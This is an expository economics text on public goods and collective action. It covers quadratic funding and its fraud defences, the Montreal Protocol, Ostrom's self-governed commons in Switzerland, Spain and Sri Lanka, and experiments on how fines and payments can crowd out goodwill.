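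The right-hand side is the donor's share of the sum of square roots. These shares add up to 1, so the donors' marginal benefits from another dollar of funding also add up to 1, the cost of that dollar. This is the Samuelson condition, and it is met without anyone having to report what the project is worth to them.

In the street-lighting example, the formula leads the neighbours to fund the efficient 9 hours, which cost 108. They give 49.5 in total, and the match covers the remaining 58.5.

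| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of 9 hours of light | 103.5 | 76.5 | 22.5 | 202.5 |
| Gift | 36.75 | 12 | 0.75 | 49.5 |
| Gain if an outside sponsor pays the match | 66.75 | 64.5 | 21.75 | 153 |
| Gain if the neighbours split the match equally | 47.25 | 45 | 2.25 | 94.5 |

Cleo, who lost 18 under the Groves-Ledyard tax, gains with matched funding even if she pays a third of the match. But the gifts are only a Nash equilibrium, so each person has to guess roughly what the others will give.

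### Who pays for the match

The last row of the table holds only if the neighbours ignore how their gifts affect their own tax bills. If they take this into account, Cleo gives nothing, because every extra dollar of funding costs her more in tax than the light it buys is worth to her. Ana and Ben give less, and the street gets 6.5 hours of light. The group gains 87.2, still more than the 65.3 it gains when each neighbour buys their own light.

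Buterin and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is inefficient once people consider the cost of the subsidy. They expect the problem to be small when each project benefits only a minority and nobody can give a negative amount to reduce a project's funding. They calculate that in a large society that allows negative gifts, projects would stop growing while another dollar would still produce about $2 in total benefits.

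An outside sponsor removes this problem but has a limited budget, so Buterin and colleagues suggest that the sponsor pay only a fraction α of the match. Funding for a project with many donors then stops growing when another dollar is still worth about 1/α dollars to them, or $10 if the sponsor pays a tenth of the match. This is far from efficient, but without a match, funding for a project with 1,000 equally keen supporters would stop growing when another dollar was still worth $1,000 to them.

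The match can use up a budget quickly. If ten times as many people each give $1, the project receives a hundred times as much. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) examined rounds run by Gitcoin, a platform that funds mostly open-source software, and found that the matching money ran out early. People tended to spread small gifts over many projects, the pattern that costs the sponsor most. Once the matching money has run out, a new gift to one project mainly takes matching money from others.

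### One donor with a hundred accounts

Under the full formula, someone who splits $100 among 100 fake accounts and gives $1 from each to their own project receives $10,000. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. Buterin and colleagues show that even if a project receives only a tenth of the formula's amount, a person posing as 20 donors still doubles their money. They conclude that the scheme will not work at all if organisers cannot control fraud.

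Real people can also cheat together, although their scheme has a social dilemma of its own. Suppose 100 people each give $1,000 to a sham project, which again receives a tenth of the formula's amount, or $1 million. Each gets back $10,000, a profit of $9,000. A member who secretly gives nothing still gets back $9,801, which is $801 more than the profit from paying in. The scheme is therefore hard to sustain among strangers, but easier among friends who trust or can watch each other. The organiser can't easily tell such a group from a close community that supports a good local project.

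The match can also be written as the sum of 2√(c<sub>i</sub>c<sub>j</sub>) over every pair of donors i and j. For example, 100 gifts of $1 form 4,950 pairs, and each pair adds $2, for a total match of $9,900. Because the match is a sum over pairs, an organiser can reduce the amount for pairs of donors who appear to be connected without rejecting anyone's gift.

### What funding rounds have tried

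Gitcoin has run the best-known rounds since 2019 and has repeatedly changed its defences. Donors at first had to collect "stamps", online credentials that help prove an account belongs to a real person. In its 20th round, in 2024, Gitcoin replaced this step with software that looked for signs of fake accounts in past transactions. It also reduced the match for connected donors through a method called connection-oriented cluster matching. In its 22nd round, Gitcoin opened the results to public review for five days before a vote to approve them.

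Gitcoin's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* describes the rules for two parts of the 24th round, in October 2025, which Gitcoin ran with the donation platform Giveth. Donors qualified for a match if the software scored them above 50 or their stamp score was above 15, and only gifts of more than $1 counted. The minimum matters because the formula matches tiny gifts at the highest rate. Without it, 10,000 fake accounts giving one cent each would turn $100 into $1 million.

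Other organisers have limited what any one project can gain. Giveth's *ENS x Octant Public Goods Round Results & Wrap-up* (2025) reports on a pool of $80,000 from which no project could take more than 7%, or $5,600. A cap limits the damage from fraud, but it also limits funding for the most popular projects, which the formula is supposed to favour. A round for Ethereum security projects in April and May 2026 had a much larger pool, 637.4 ETH (Ethereum's currency), for 134 projects. EtherWorld's *Ethereum Security QF Round Closes With Record 637 ETH Matching Pool* (2026) describes its matching as "expert-weighted". Weighting by expertise makes fake accounts less useful, but it makes the process more like a decision by a panel of judges.

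The money taken by fake accounts is hard to measure, because the accounts a filter rejects include some real people and do not include the best fakes. The organiser of a climate project in one Gitcoin round complained that the filter had discarded donors who were certainly genuine. Cooperation between real accounts is easier to see, and the 2020 study of Gitcoin's data found many project owners giving to each other's projects. This could be mutual support or an exchange of favours at the sponsor's expense.

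The rounds show that quadratic funding can distribute money, but not that it does so efficiently, because nobody knows what the projects were worth to the donors. A former Gitcoin executive credits the method with $70 million in "outcomes", but that figure does not measure the projects' value to donors. In mid-2025 Gitcoin dissolved the unit that ran its grants, though its rounds continued with partners such as Giveth.

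### A treaty that needed enough members

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, combined a threshold with a penalty for staying out. It took effect only once at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's use of these chemicals, had joined. It also banned trade in the chemicals, and in products containing them, between members and outsiders. Suppose ten countries each lose 40 by joining such a treaty, and a country loses 10 for every country with which it can no longer trade. If nobody else joins, a country loses 130 by joining and nothing by staying out. If the other nine all join, it loses 40 by joining and 90 by staying out. Joining becomes the better choice once seven others have joined, so the ban turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and a minimum membership can carry countries past the tipping point.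 Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, interpret the Montreal Protocol this way, but warn that a weaker trade threat would leave the prisoner's dilemma in place. According to Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, members never had to impose the ban. Outsiders believed the threat because the ban would also have kept production from moving to countries outside the treaty. Rich countries also paid poorer ones for the cost of complying, contributing $2.27 billion by July 2007. The problem was easier than most, however. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points out that reasonable substitutes for the chemicals existed and that most countries expected to gain more than they spent, some of them even if they acted alone.

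## Villages that govern their own commons

Like the countries that joined the Montreal Protocol, some villages have written their own rules, in this case for sharing pastures, forests and canals. A few have done so for more than 500 years. Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the commons*, used these villages to challenge two popular recommendations, both based on Hardin's pasture. Some policy analysts wanted the state to take control of shared resources, and others wanted to divide them into private property. Each camp tended to call its own remedy the only solution.

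### What the two standard remedies assume

In Ostrom's example, two herders share a meadow. Each earns 10 if both limit their herds and nothing if both overgraze. A herder who overgrazes alone earns 11, and the other loses 1. Overgrazing is therefore the dominant strategy. A state fine of 2 for overgrazing makes restraint dominant if inspectors never make mistakes.

Suppose instead that the inspectors are right 70% of the time, so they fine 70% of those who overgraze and 30% of those who don't. The table shows what a herder can expect to earn.

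| | Other herder limits their herd | Other herder overgrazes |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the herd | 9.4 | –1.6 |
| Overgraze | 9.6 | –1.4 |

Overgrazing is dominant again, and both herders end up with –1.4, which is worse than having no inspectors. The inspectors have to be right more than 75% of the time for the fine to deter overgrazing. A fine of 5 would lower this threshold to 60%, but honest herders fined by mistake would also pay more.

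Dividing the meadow has a different weakness. If rain falls on one half this year and the other half next year, each year the herder with the dry half has too little grass and may overgraze it. A large shared pasture spreads that risk. Fish and flowing water are even harder to divide because they move.

Ostrom added a third option, in which the herders write their own contract and pay someone to enforce it. If the enforcer charges 4 in total, each herder keeps 8. Neither can end up worse off than before, because both must sign the contract. The herders know the meadow and see each other's animals every day, so the enforcer needs few inspectors. Ostrom did not claim this was the only way out of the dilemma, and warned that herders can misjudge how much grazing the meadow can support.

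### The pasture at Törbel

Törbel is a village of about 600 people on a steep, dry slope in the Swiss canton of Valais. Ostrom relied on the research of the anthropologist Robert Netting, who found written records of the village's land rights going back to 1224. Families own their grain fields, gardens and hay meadows privately. They share the forest and the high summer pasture, where hired herders look after the cows and make cheese. In 1483 the residents founded an association to regulate this shared land.

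Only citizens of Törbel may use the village's pasture. Buying land there does not give someone grazing rights, and the existing members decide whether to admit newcomers. Since 1517, no citizen has been allowed to send more cows up the mountain than they can feed through the winter. A local official fines anyone who exceeds this limit and keeps half the fine. The cattle owners meet every year to elect officials and discuss the rules, and they usually share the work of repairing paths and barns in proportion to the number of cows each sends.

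The winter rule limits how many cows a family can graze on the shared pasture because the family must feed them in winter with hay from its own meadows. Nobody can buy twenty calves in spring, fatten them on the pasture and sell them in autumn. If ten families each have hay for five cows, at most 50 cows will graze there in summer. But the limit depends on the hay supply, not on how many cows the pasture can support. If the pasture can feed 60 cows, a limit of 50 protects it, but if the families doubled their hay, the same rule would allow 100.

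Other Swiss villages set each family's share of the grazing by the land it owns, the hay it grows or the shares it holds in a cooperative. Ostrom reported that overgrazing was rare on these pastures. Where it happened, the limits had been too loose, or several villages had used the same pasture without common rules.

Törbel's residents had lived with both private and common ownership for centuries, so they did not share land simply because they had never thought of dividing it. Netting concluded that common ownership suits land that yields little per hectare, produces unreliably, is hard to improve, and can be used well only over a large area and by many people. About four-fifths of Switzerland's alpine territory is in some form of common ownership. Tobias Haller and colleagues report that Swiss commoners' organisations have managed alpine pastures and forests for several centuries and have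 shaped the country's landscape.

### Irrigation in Valencia

Farmers around the Spanish city of Valencia depend on water from the Turia River, whose flow used to vary greatly from year to year. Seven of the main canals have their own farmers' associations. The right to water belongs to the land, and only fields irrigated before the Christian conquest of 1238 have a full claim.

When water is scarce, the farmers along a canal take turns, usually starting with those at the top. On their turn, farmers may take as much water as their crops need but must not waste any. Anyone who isn't ready waits for the next round. In a severe drought, the crops in greatest need get water first, and officials decide how long each farmer may irrigate.

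The farmers of each canal elect a chief official, the syndic, who must farm land on that canal. The syndic employs guards to patrol it. Every Thursday morning the syndics meet as a court outside the cathedral. They hear complaints without lawyers and decide on the spot while other farmers watch. The syndic of the canal involved in a complaint does not take part in the decision.

Surviving books of fines from Castellón, a nearby town with a similar system, record 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards started about two-thirds of the cases, and other farmers started the rest. About 200 fines a year were for taking water illegally. Ostrom estimated that roughly 1,000 irrigators each had about 25 chances a year to steal water, or 25,000 in total, so the recorded rate of theft was 0.8%. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, the actual rate would have been only about 3%.

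The typical fine was a few pennies, while stolen water could save a whole season's crop. By Becker's reasoning, which compares the gain from an offence with the expected penalty, far more farmers should have stolen. The farmers obeyed even though the accuser received a third of each fine and the syndic the rest. In Alam and Rai's experiments, paying punishers made people less willing to share. The Spanish officials, however, worked for the farmers, who could dismiss them, and the fines were too small to make anyone rich.

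### Why watching can be cheap

Water turns and herd limits make it easy to see when someone breaks a rule. Near the end of a turn, a farmer in Valencia would like to keep the water a little longer. The next farmer would like to start early, and is already standing by the canal because missing the turn would mean waiting for another round. Each stops the other from cheating just by being there.

In Törbel, the cows go up the mountain together, and the herders count them on arrival because each family's share of the cheese depends on how many cows it sends. A family that hid a cow would lose that cow's share, so families have a reason to report their herds honestly. Counting cows once is also much easier than measuring how much grass each family's animals eat over a summer. Hay is harder to check, but neighbours can see a family's meadows and winter barn.

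A rule that gave each farmer a fixed volume of water might divide the river more precisely, but someone would have to measure the flow at every gate. Ostrom argued that people who write their own rules learn to take this kind of work into account, because they either do it themselves or pay for it.

### A fishing village that could not limit its nets

Mawelle, a fishing village in southern Sri Lanka, had a clever system of turns but still failed. Many of its roughly 300 fishers used nets half a mile long, which crews hauled onto the beach. The beach had room for only two nets at a time, so the fishers arranged all the nets in a fixed sequence that gave each one a chance at the best place and time of day. The anthropologist Paul Alexander lived there for two years around 1970 and never saw a dispute about whose turn it was.

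The village could not stop people from adding nets. Eight people owned each net, so 20 nets made 160 shares. If a man with one share left it to two sons, each received 1/320 of the yearly catch. If one son inherited the whole share and the other helped to build a 21st net, each had a full share, or 1/168. The family's income almost doubled, and everyone else's fell by about 5%. The new net added hardly anything to the total catch, because the beach was already full.

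A 1933 law froze the number of nets at any site. The village registered 32, but officials did not enforce the limit. A new road and an ice factory then raised the price of fish, and by 1945 there were 71 nets. The fishers petitioned the government four times in the 1940s and won a limit of 77, which slowed the growth. In the 1960s, two local leaders used their political connections to register 24 more nets. The other fishers tried to keep these out by restarting the sequence before the new nets had their turn. The dispute led to a fight at sea, and armed police arrived to make sure the new nets were included. By 1971 Mawelle had about 100 nets, when 20 to 30 would have been enough, and the average net went into the water seven times that year.

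The villagers understood what was happening, and most of the fishers wanted the limit, but they could not enforce it against someone who could appeal to a politician.

### Eight design principles

Ostrom looked for what the lasting institutions had in common. Their specific rules differed, so she described eight broader principles, the last of which applies only to larger systems.

| Principle | What it changes in the dilemma |
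|---|---|
| The resource and its users have clear boundaries | Who takes part: outsiders can't take what members leave |
| Rules fit local conditions, and benefits match contributions | What people may take, and whether contributing is worthwhile |
| Most people affected by the rules can help change them | Who decides, and how much local knowledge the rules reflect |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | What people know about each other, and the chance of being caught |
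| Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious offences | The payoff from breaking a rule, and the harm from a mistaken penalty |
| Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | What counts as a breach, so that an honest mistake doesn't look like cheating |
| The government accepts the users' right to organise | Whether a rule-breaker can get the rules overturned from outside |
| Large systems consist of smaller groups within larger ones | The size of each dilemma, and the harm groups do to each other |

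Nine irrigation groups in the Philippines that share a river received water roughly in proportion to the labour and materials they supplied. Three groups supplied 48% of the labour and materials and received 55% of the water. Another three supplied 30% and received 25%, and the last three supplied 22% and received 20%. Dividing the water differently would have produced more rice, but the groups that gained water would have owed more work, and some might not have been able to supply it.

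The principles also support each other. Ostrom thought that villagers promise to follow the rules, except in an emergency, as long as most others do. This gives them the payoffs of an assurance game, and monitoring gives them the trust they need to cooperate. A farmer who watches the canal helps everyone, but also learns whether enough others are obeying to make it sensible to do the same. This gives farmers a selfish reason to do some of the watching, which reduces second-order free-riding.

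Small penalties suit a conditional promise because they get a normally honest person to follow the rules again without making an enemy. In the Japanese mountain villages that Ostrom discussed, patrols demanded cash and sake for an occasional offence. Villages also kept the illegal harvest and returned an offender's tools and horses only after the offender had paid a fine, which was higher for serious offences. In the worst cases they shunned or expelled people. A patrolman in Hirano once found thirty people, including heads of leading households, cutting poles before the permitted date. They thought the headman had chosen the date badly and that they could lose their vegetables if they waited. Their fine was a donation to the village school.

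None of the failed cases that Ostrom examined met more than three of the principles, and Mawelle met only two. The lasting cases met every principle that applied to them, but this proves little because she had derived the principles from those cases. She called the list speculative and did not claim that every principle was necessary.

### Talking and penalties in the laboratory

*Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions*, a later chapter by Ostrom, reports that people in laboratory experiments overharvested when they decided anonymously and could not communicate, but not when they could talk face to face. Talking does not change anyone's payoffs, so selfish players should ignore each other's promises.

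In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) compared talk alone, penalties alone and the two together. Students in groups of eight received tokens every round and could invest them safely or in a shared resource. Each safe token paid 5 cents. If the group put X tokens into the resource, it paid out 23X – 0.25X² cents, divided in proportion to what each person had put in. The group's gain over the safe investment is 18X – 0.25X², which is highest at 36 tokens. In the Nash equilibrium each student puts in 8 tokens, for a total of 64, and the group gets 40% of the maximum gain. At 72 tokens the gain disappears.

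The table shows the groups in which each student had 25 tokens a round. Penalties cost money both to the person who imposed them and to the target.

| Rules | Share of the possible gain | After subtracting the cost of penalties |
|---|---|---|
| No talking, no penalties | 21% | 21% |
| Penalties only | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion | 55% | 55% |
| Repeated discussions | 73% | 73% |
| One discussion, and the group chose to have penalties | 93% | 90% |

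Students used the discussions to work out how much each should put in. When the total later exceeded what they had agreed, they scolded the culprits without knowing who they were. Penalties without discussion cost more than they gained, as peer punishment did on average in the experiments by Alsobay and colleagues. The result for groups that chose penalties is harder to interpret, because students who voted for them may have been more cooperative from the start. Groups that held the discussion and rejected penalties reached only 56%.

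Marco Janssen, Ostrom and colleagues later used a more realistic game, in which participants moved figures around a screen to collect tokens that grew back if enough remained. Their paper, *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010), reports that penalties increased the harvest only when combined with communication.

### Do the principles work outside the laboratory?

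Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás reviewed about 90 studies of community-managed resources in 2010 and found that the evidence supported the principles well. They suggested splitting three of the principles in two, for example by separating clear membership from clear boundaries around the resource, and monitoring of members from monitoring of the resource. In 2016 Jacopo Baggio and colleagues compared 69 cases and found that the importance of each principle depended on the resource. Clear membership mattered most for resources that move, such as fish, and monitoring mattered most for those that stay in place, such as forests. Rules that fitted local conditions, and benefits that matched contributions, mattered for both.

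These reviews compare groups that already had different rules, so the rules may not have caused the success. For example, a group whose members trust each other may both look after its forest and find it easy to organise patrols.

Research in Ethiopia supports this concern. In 2010 Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld had members of 49 forest user groups play a cooperation game, and compared the results with the state of their forests. Groups with more conditional cooperators, people who give more when others do, had healthier forests. These people also spent more time patrolling. In 2015 Kosfeld and Rustagi had leaders of such groups decide whom to punish in a similar game. The forests did better under leaders whose punishments promoted equality and efficiency, and worse under those who punished indiscriminately. Groups with the same written rules can therefore get quite different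 results.

Randomised trials can separate the effect of a rule from the influence of the people who adopt it. In 2021, Tara Slough and colleagues reported coordinated trials in Brazil, China, Costa Rica, Liberia, Peru and Uganda. Charities or governments helped 400 randomly chosen communities start monitoring a shared forest or water source, while another 347 served as a comparison. Most of the 400 monitored regularly for a year. On average, people in the 400 communities used the resource less, knew more about it and were more satisfied with how it was managed, but the effects were modest.

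The results behind this average varied widely. In the Peruvian trial, paid community monitors received satellite alerts about deforestation on their phones and checked the sites on foot. Forest loss fell by about half in the first year, and by less in the second. In Uganda, Sabrina Eisenbarth, Louis Graham and Anouk Rigterink found no effect on an overall measure of how much people used the forest. Forest loss rose in areas that nobody was monitoring, including some near villages outside the study. The researchers think part of this increase came from people moving their woodcutting to avoid penalties.

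The trials tested only monitoring, one of the eight principles, and outsiders introduced it. They show that communities will adopt monitoring and that it can help a little within a year, but not what a full set of self-made rules achieves over several generations.

### How far the lessons travel

Ostrom chose her main cases because they had lasted, and nobody knows how many similar villages tried and failed. The early history of these institutions is also lost. Historians of Valencia have disputed parts of her account. She treated a meeting of irrigators in 1435 as a milestone, but it was probably an ordinary meeting whose minutes happened to survive. Her failed cases and the later trials partly address the selection problem. They support the claim that communities can manage a resource themselves, but not any estimate of how often they will.

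The successful villages were also unusually favourable places for cooperation. Families farmed the same plots for generations and expected their grandchildren to inherit them, so they had reason to value a reputation for honesty and care about the future. They also did not differ greatly in wealth or ethnicity. Size may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Valencia's canals serve 16,000 hectares, mostly in tiny farms, and the largest system in Ostrom's book had about 15,000 users. But a later handbook chapter, Ostrom (2002), still listed group size and differences between members as unsolved puzzles.

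Long survival also does not make an institution fair. Some Swiss communities gave poorer residents limited rights to the commons or none. In Alicante, another of Ostrom's lasting Spanish cases, a farmer needed 1.8 hectares to vote in the irrigation assembly, although 63% of farms were smaller than one hectare. Historians describe an elected oligarchy running the canals around Valencia. The principle of clear boundaries does not prevent this, because its purpose is to exclude people. The requirement that most users be able to change the rules matters more, but Alicante casts doubt on how strictly Ostrom applied it. She acknowledged that local rules may be neither efficient nor fair.

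Even a fair and well-run group depends on the state, because a court or a minister can override its rules, as happened in Mawelle. In Nepal, villagers began to overuse their forests after the government nationalised them, and in 1978 the government started handing control back. The principles include official recognition, which a village can't supply itself.

Scale is the hardest problem. The usual solution is to build large systems out of small ones, as in Valencia, where the irrigators on each canal run their own affairs and the syndics decide together when to switch to the rules for low water. But someone has to create the upper level, and the attempt can fail. In the Mojave Desert in California, a water agency treated about fifteen underground basins as one, although some were not connected and users disagreed about which were short of water. It went to court in 1966 to settle everyone's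 rights and gave up in 1974, whereas nearby basins had reached agreements one at a time.

### What an outsider can still do

An outside designer can provide what users can't easily provide for themselves. A government can recognise a group's right to exclude outsiders and refuse to register the 78th net. It can also pay for measurements, such as the satellite alerts in Peru, and offer a cheap court when local talks fail. Where one group's use harms another, as in Uganda's unmonitored forests, it can bring the groups together.

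An outsider can also help people start talking. In Andhra Pradesh, India, Ruth Meinzen-Dick and colleagues had villagers play a game in which their crop choices used up shared groundwater, and then discuss the game as a community. Communities that played were later more likely to keep water records and adopt rules than others in the same programme. The researchers did not assign communities to the game at random, so the difference may partly reflect which communities took part.

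The most ambitious example in Ostrom's book is Gal Oya, a large irrigation scheme in Sri Lanka. By the late 1970s its channels were broken, and farmers trusted neither each other nor the engineers. The official plan was to test a single model of organisation for 19,000 farmers within four years. A Sri Lankan research institute and Cornell University rejected that goal. They sent young graduates from farming families to live in the area, meet each farmer and bring together the dozen or so who shared a field channel. Each group began with a problem it could solve, such as a broken gate or a silted channel. Later, the groups chose representatives by consensus and formed larger councils, which negotiated with the engineers.

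Conditions improved sharply after the groups formed, though there was no comparison group. Before then, 80% of farmers rated channel clearing as poor, and by 1986 only 6% did. On one channel, Sinhalese farmers upstream and Tamil farmers downstream dug out tree roots together in three days, and water reached the far end for the first time in about twenty years. The water allowed farmers to cultivate 1,000 more acres.

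The programme also had limits. Almost all the graduates left when permanent jobs came up elsewhere. Farmers finished only 30% to 60% of the channel repairs, which they were expected to do without pay while contractors earned good money for similar work. Ostrom classed Gal Oya as fragile because the government had not clearly guaranteed the farmers' rights, so new engineers who thought farmers had little to offer could have undone the work.

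## The day-care fine and other incentives that backfire

Valencia's farmers mostly obeyed their water rules, although the usual fine was only a few pennies. In Haifa, Israel, a small fine for picking children up late from day care made parents late more often, and they did not return to their old habits when the fine ended.

### The Haifa experiment

Private day-care centres in Haifa closed at 4pm, but some parents came late, and a teacher had to wait with their children for no extra pay. The parents' contract mentioned no consequences for lateness. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, tested a fine in ten of these centres over 20 weeks in 1998.

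For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late pick-ups. At the start of week 5, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. The other four centres were the control group. The six centres added the fines to the monthly bill of about $380, and the owner kept the money. At the start of week 17 they cancelled the fine without explanation.

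| Late pick-ups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–8, fine | Weeks 9–16, fine | Weeks 17–20, fine cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 12.3 | 18.5 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 8.3 |

Lateness rose in all six centres, from roughly 5% of pick-ups to 11%. It dipped slightly in the first week of the fine and then climbed for about a month, as if parents were testing how much lateness the centres would tolerate.

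### Why a fine might increase lateness

One explanation is that parents had felt they should not take advantage of a teacher's generosity, but felt entitled to come late whenever it suited them once they were paying 10 shekels for it. Gneezy and Rustichini found something similar when they paid students a flat fee to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. Students who also earned a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than those who earned only the flat fee.

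The other explanation is that parents learned from the fine that the owner was lenient. Suppose some owners would expel a child whose parents come late, while others would at most charge a fine smaller than the benefit of coming late. Parents who don't know which kind of owner they face will try to come on time. Once an owner introduces a small fine, parents conclude that nothing worse will follow, and they still believe this after the fine ends.

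Lateness stayed level in the last four weeks, after the fine was removed, which fits this second account better. If the fine had worked only as a price, lateness should have risen when it became free, or fallen if parents' sense of duty came back. Gneezy and Rustichini also point out that lateness may sustain itself, because parents know that being late adds little to the teacher's burden when the teacher already has to wait for other children.

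### Criticism and later studies

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein found the result hard to believe. Bet On It's *Revenge of the Game Theorist* quotes his complaints that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the experiment in ten centres, this time recording each family's lateness, and the managers agreed to take calls from Rubinstein. Lateness rose again in the six centres with the fine, and rose further after the fine ended.

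Late pickups increased most among families who had already been late most often. This fits poorly with the idea that the fine destroyed a sense of duty, since those families presumably had less of it to lose. They may have limited their lateness mainly because they feared a harsher response.

The same researchers ran both experiments, each with only six fined centres. When other researchers described the situation to people in an online survey, respondents said a fine would make them more punctual and they would go back to their earlier behaviour once it ended. But people may not know how they would react to a real fine.

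The French town of Asnières-sur-Seine had more success when it began, in January 2013, to fine parents who came late to its 32 after-school centres. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) estimates that late pick-ups fell by about 40%, from 159 a month to 96. Only 11 centres had usable records from before the fine. Between January and May their total of late pick-ups fell from 271 to 157, although it rose in three of them. There was no control group, so other changes may explain part of the drop.

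The French fine differed from the one in Haifa in several ways. It rose with every quarter of an hour of lateness, from €1 for the poorest families to €10 for the richest, and repeat offenders could lose their place. Parents, staff and officials spent a year designing it, and the town justified it by pointing to the burden on staff rather than the cost. Deschamps and Pénin think all these features helped, but their data can't show which mattered most.

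### A model of crowding out

Suppose parents' sense of duty makes being late as unpleasant as losing 8 shekels, but any fine reduces this to 2 shekels. A parent comes late whenever the convenience is worth more than the duty and the fine combined. The table shows how many of 100 parents would be late if the value of the convenience is spread evenly between 0 and 10 shekels.

| Fine | Sense of duty | Total cost of being late | Parents who come late |
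|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 | 20 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 70 |
| 5 | 2 | 7 | 30 |
| 6 | 2 | 8 | 20 |
| 7 | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| 8 | 2 | 10 | 0 |

A fine of 5 does worse than no fine, and only a fine above 6 does better. If the centre cancels the fine and the sense of duty stays at 2, 80 parents come late.

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, distinguish the effect of having any incentive at all from the effect of its size. In a simplified version of their model, a parent's motive to be punctual is

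s + d(1 + c + ms)

where s is the fine, d is the sense of duty without a fine, c is the proportional change in duty when any fine exists, and m is the further change for each shekel of the fine. The table uses d = 8, c = –0.75 and m = 0, which gives s + 2. If instead c = 0 and m = –0.1, each shekel destroys 0.8 of duty and so adds only 0.2 to the motive. A fine of 5 then raises the motive from 8 to 9, when a designer who ignored crowding out would have expected 13. If m is below –0.125, each extra shekel makes things worse until no duty is left.

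An incentive can therefore raise contributions and still crowd out goodwill. The economists Bernd Irlenbusch and Gabriele Ruchala had 192 German students play a public-goods game in which a selfish player would give 25 units. Without a bonus, the students gave 37. A large bonus for the highest contributor raised the selfish choice to 50, but the students gave only 53, so the amount they gave out of goodwill fell from 12 units to 3.

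Crowding out can justify a larger incentive rather than a smaller one. A centre that has tried a fine of 5 and seen lateness rise could reasonably raise the fine to 8. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes compare this to a doctor who finds a medicine weaker than expected and prescribes a stronger dose.

### What others learn from a payment

In 2006 the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole suggested another reason payments can fail. People help partly because they want to look generous, and a payment makes it harder for others to tell whether someone was being generous or wanted the money.

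Suppose 40 people regularly give blood. The time and discomfort are a burden of 12 to each of them, but giving brings satisfaction worth 3 and admiration worth up to 10, so they gain 1. A clinic then offers everyone a payment of 3. This attracts 30 students with plenty of free time, for whom the burden is only 2 and who care about neither the cause nor their reputation. Observers can't tell the two groups apart, and only 40 of the 70 donors care about the cause, so admiration is now worth 5.7 instead of 10. The regular donors get 3 + 3 + 5.7 = 11.7, which is less than their burden of 12, so they begin to drop out. As they leave, admiration falls further, until only the 30 students are left. A payment above 9 would have kept the regular donors even if nobody admired them.

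If this account is right, payments should do less harm when nobody sees who gives. Dan Ariely, Anat Bracha and Stephan Meier tested this in 2009 by having people do a simple task to earn money for charity. Paying the participants too made them work harder in private, but had little effect when others would learn how much they had done.

In an earlier paper, Bénabou and Tirole studied what people learn from the incentives they are offered. Someone who offers a large reward may know that the task is unpleasant, and someone who threatens a fine may expect others to behave badly. Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach found evidence for the second effect in an experiment with German students. One player sent money to another, the experimenters tripled it, and the second player decided how much to return. The first player could threaten a fine for returning too little or openly decline to threaten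 one. Only a third declined, but they earned 50% more than those who threatened. The threat did the most harm when the first player demanded most of the gains, and it made little difference when the demand left the second player at least half.

### A weak rule in Colombian villages

Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (1999), in *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out*, tested an outside rule in a game with 14 groups of eight villagers in rural Colombia, who depended on nearby forests and faced a similar problem in their own lives. In each round, players chose how many months, from 0 to 8, to spend collecting firewood, which earned more than other work but eroded the soil and spoiled everyone's water. The group earned the most if each player chose 1 month. In the Nash equilibrium, they would all choose 6 and earn only about 24% as much.

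At first the players could not talk, and they chose 4.4 months on average, well below the 6 months predicted for selfish players. After 8 to 11 rounds, nine groups could talk for three minutes between rounds. The other five still could not talk, but faced a quota of 1 month. Each player had a 1 in 16 chance of being inspected, and inspected players lost 100 points for every month above the quota. The expected penalty of 6.25 points for each extra month was too small to make selfish players obey the quota, but it should have lowered their choice from 6 months to 5 and raised their earnings by about 73%.

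The quota worked for a few rounds. Players cut their choices to below 2 months in the first round, but by the end their choices were back above 4 months. In the last three rounds the regulated groups earned 366 points a round, compared with 403 just before the rule took effect. The groups that talked lowered their choices to 3.5 months, and their earnings rose from 370 to 471 points.

Cardenas and colleagues measured goodwill by how far players stayed below the choice that would have earned them the most, given what the others did. In the regulated groups, this gap shrank from 3.5 months to 1.7. Before the rule, the villagers had restrained themselves even though it reduced their earnings. Afterwards, many seemed to weigh the gain from exceeding the quota against the risk of being inspected. The rule could do little for people who already showed more restraint than it could produce in selfish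 players.

The evidence comes from only five regulated groups, and one of them responded very differently, earning 641 points a round at the end. The experiment also did not test a quota combined with talking, which is closer to how villages work. In a later experiment by Cardenas that Bowles and Polanía-Reyes discuss, a small fine from outside appeared to strengthen villagers' restraint, and a larger fine had almost no additional effect. Cardenas thinks the fine reminded people that their choices affected everyone. The same kind of penalty can therefore displace people's goodwill or remind them of it.

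### Paying for blood

The best-known argument about crowding out comes from *The Gift Relationship* (1970), in which the British social researcher Richard Titmuss compared blood donation in Britain, where donors were unpaid, and the United States, where some were paid. He argued that payment discourages people who give out of goodwill and attracts people with reasons to hide an illness. Most economists of the time were unconvinced, because he had little direct evidence that payment reduced giving.

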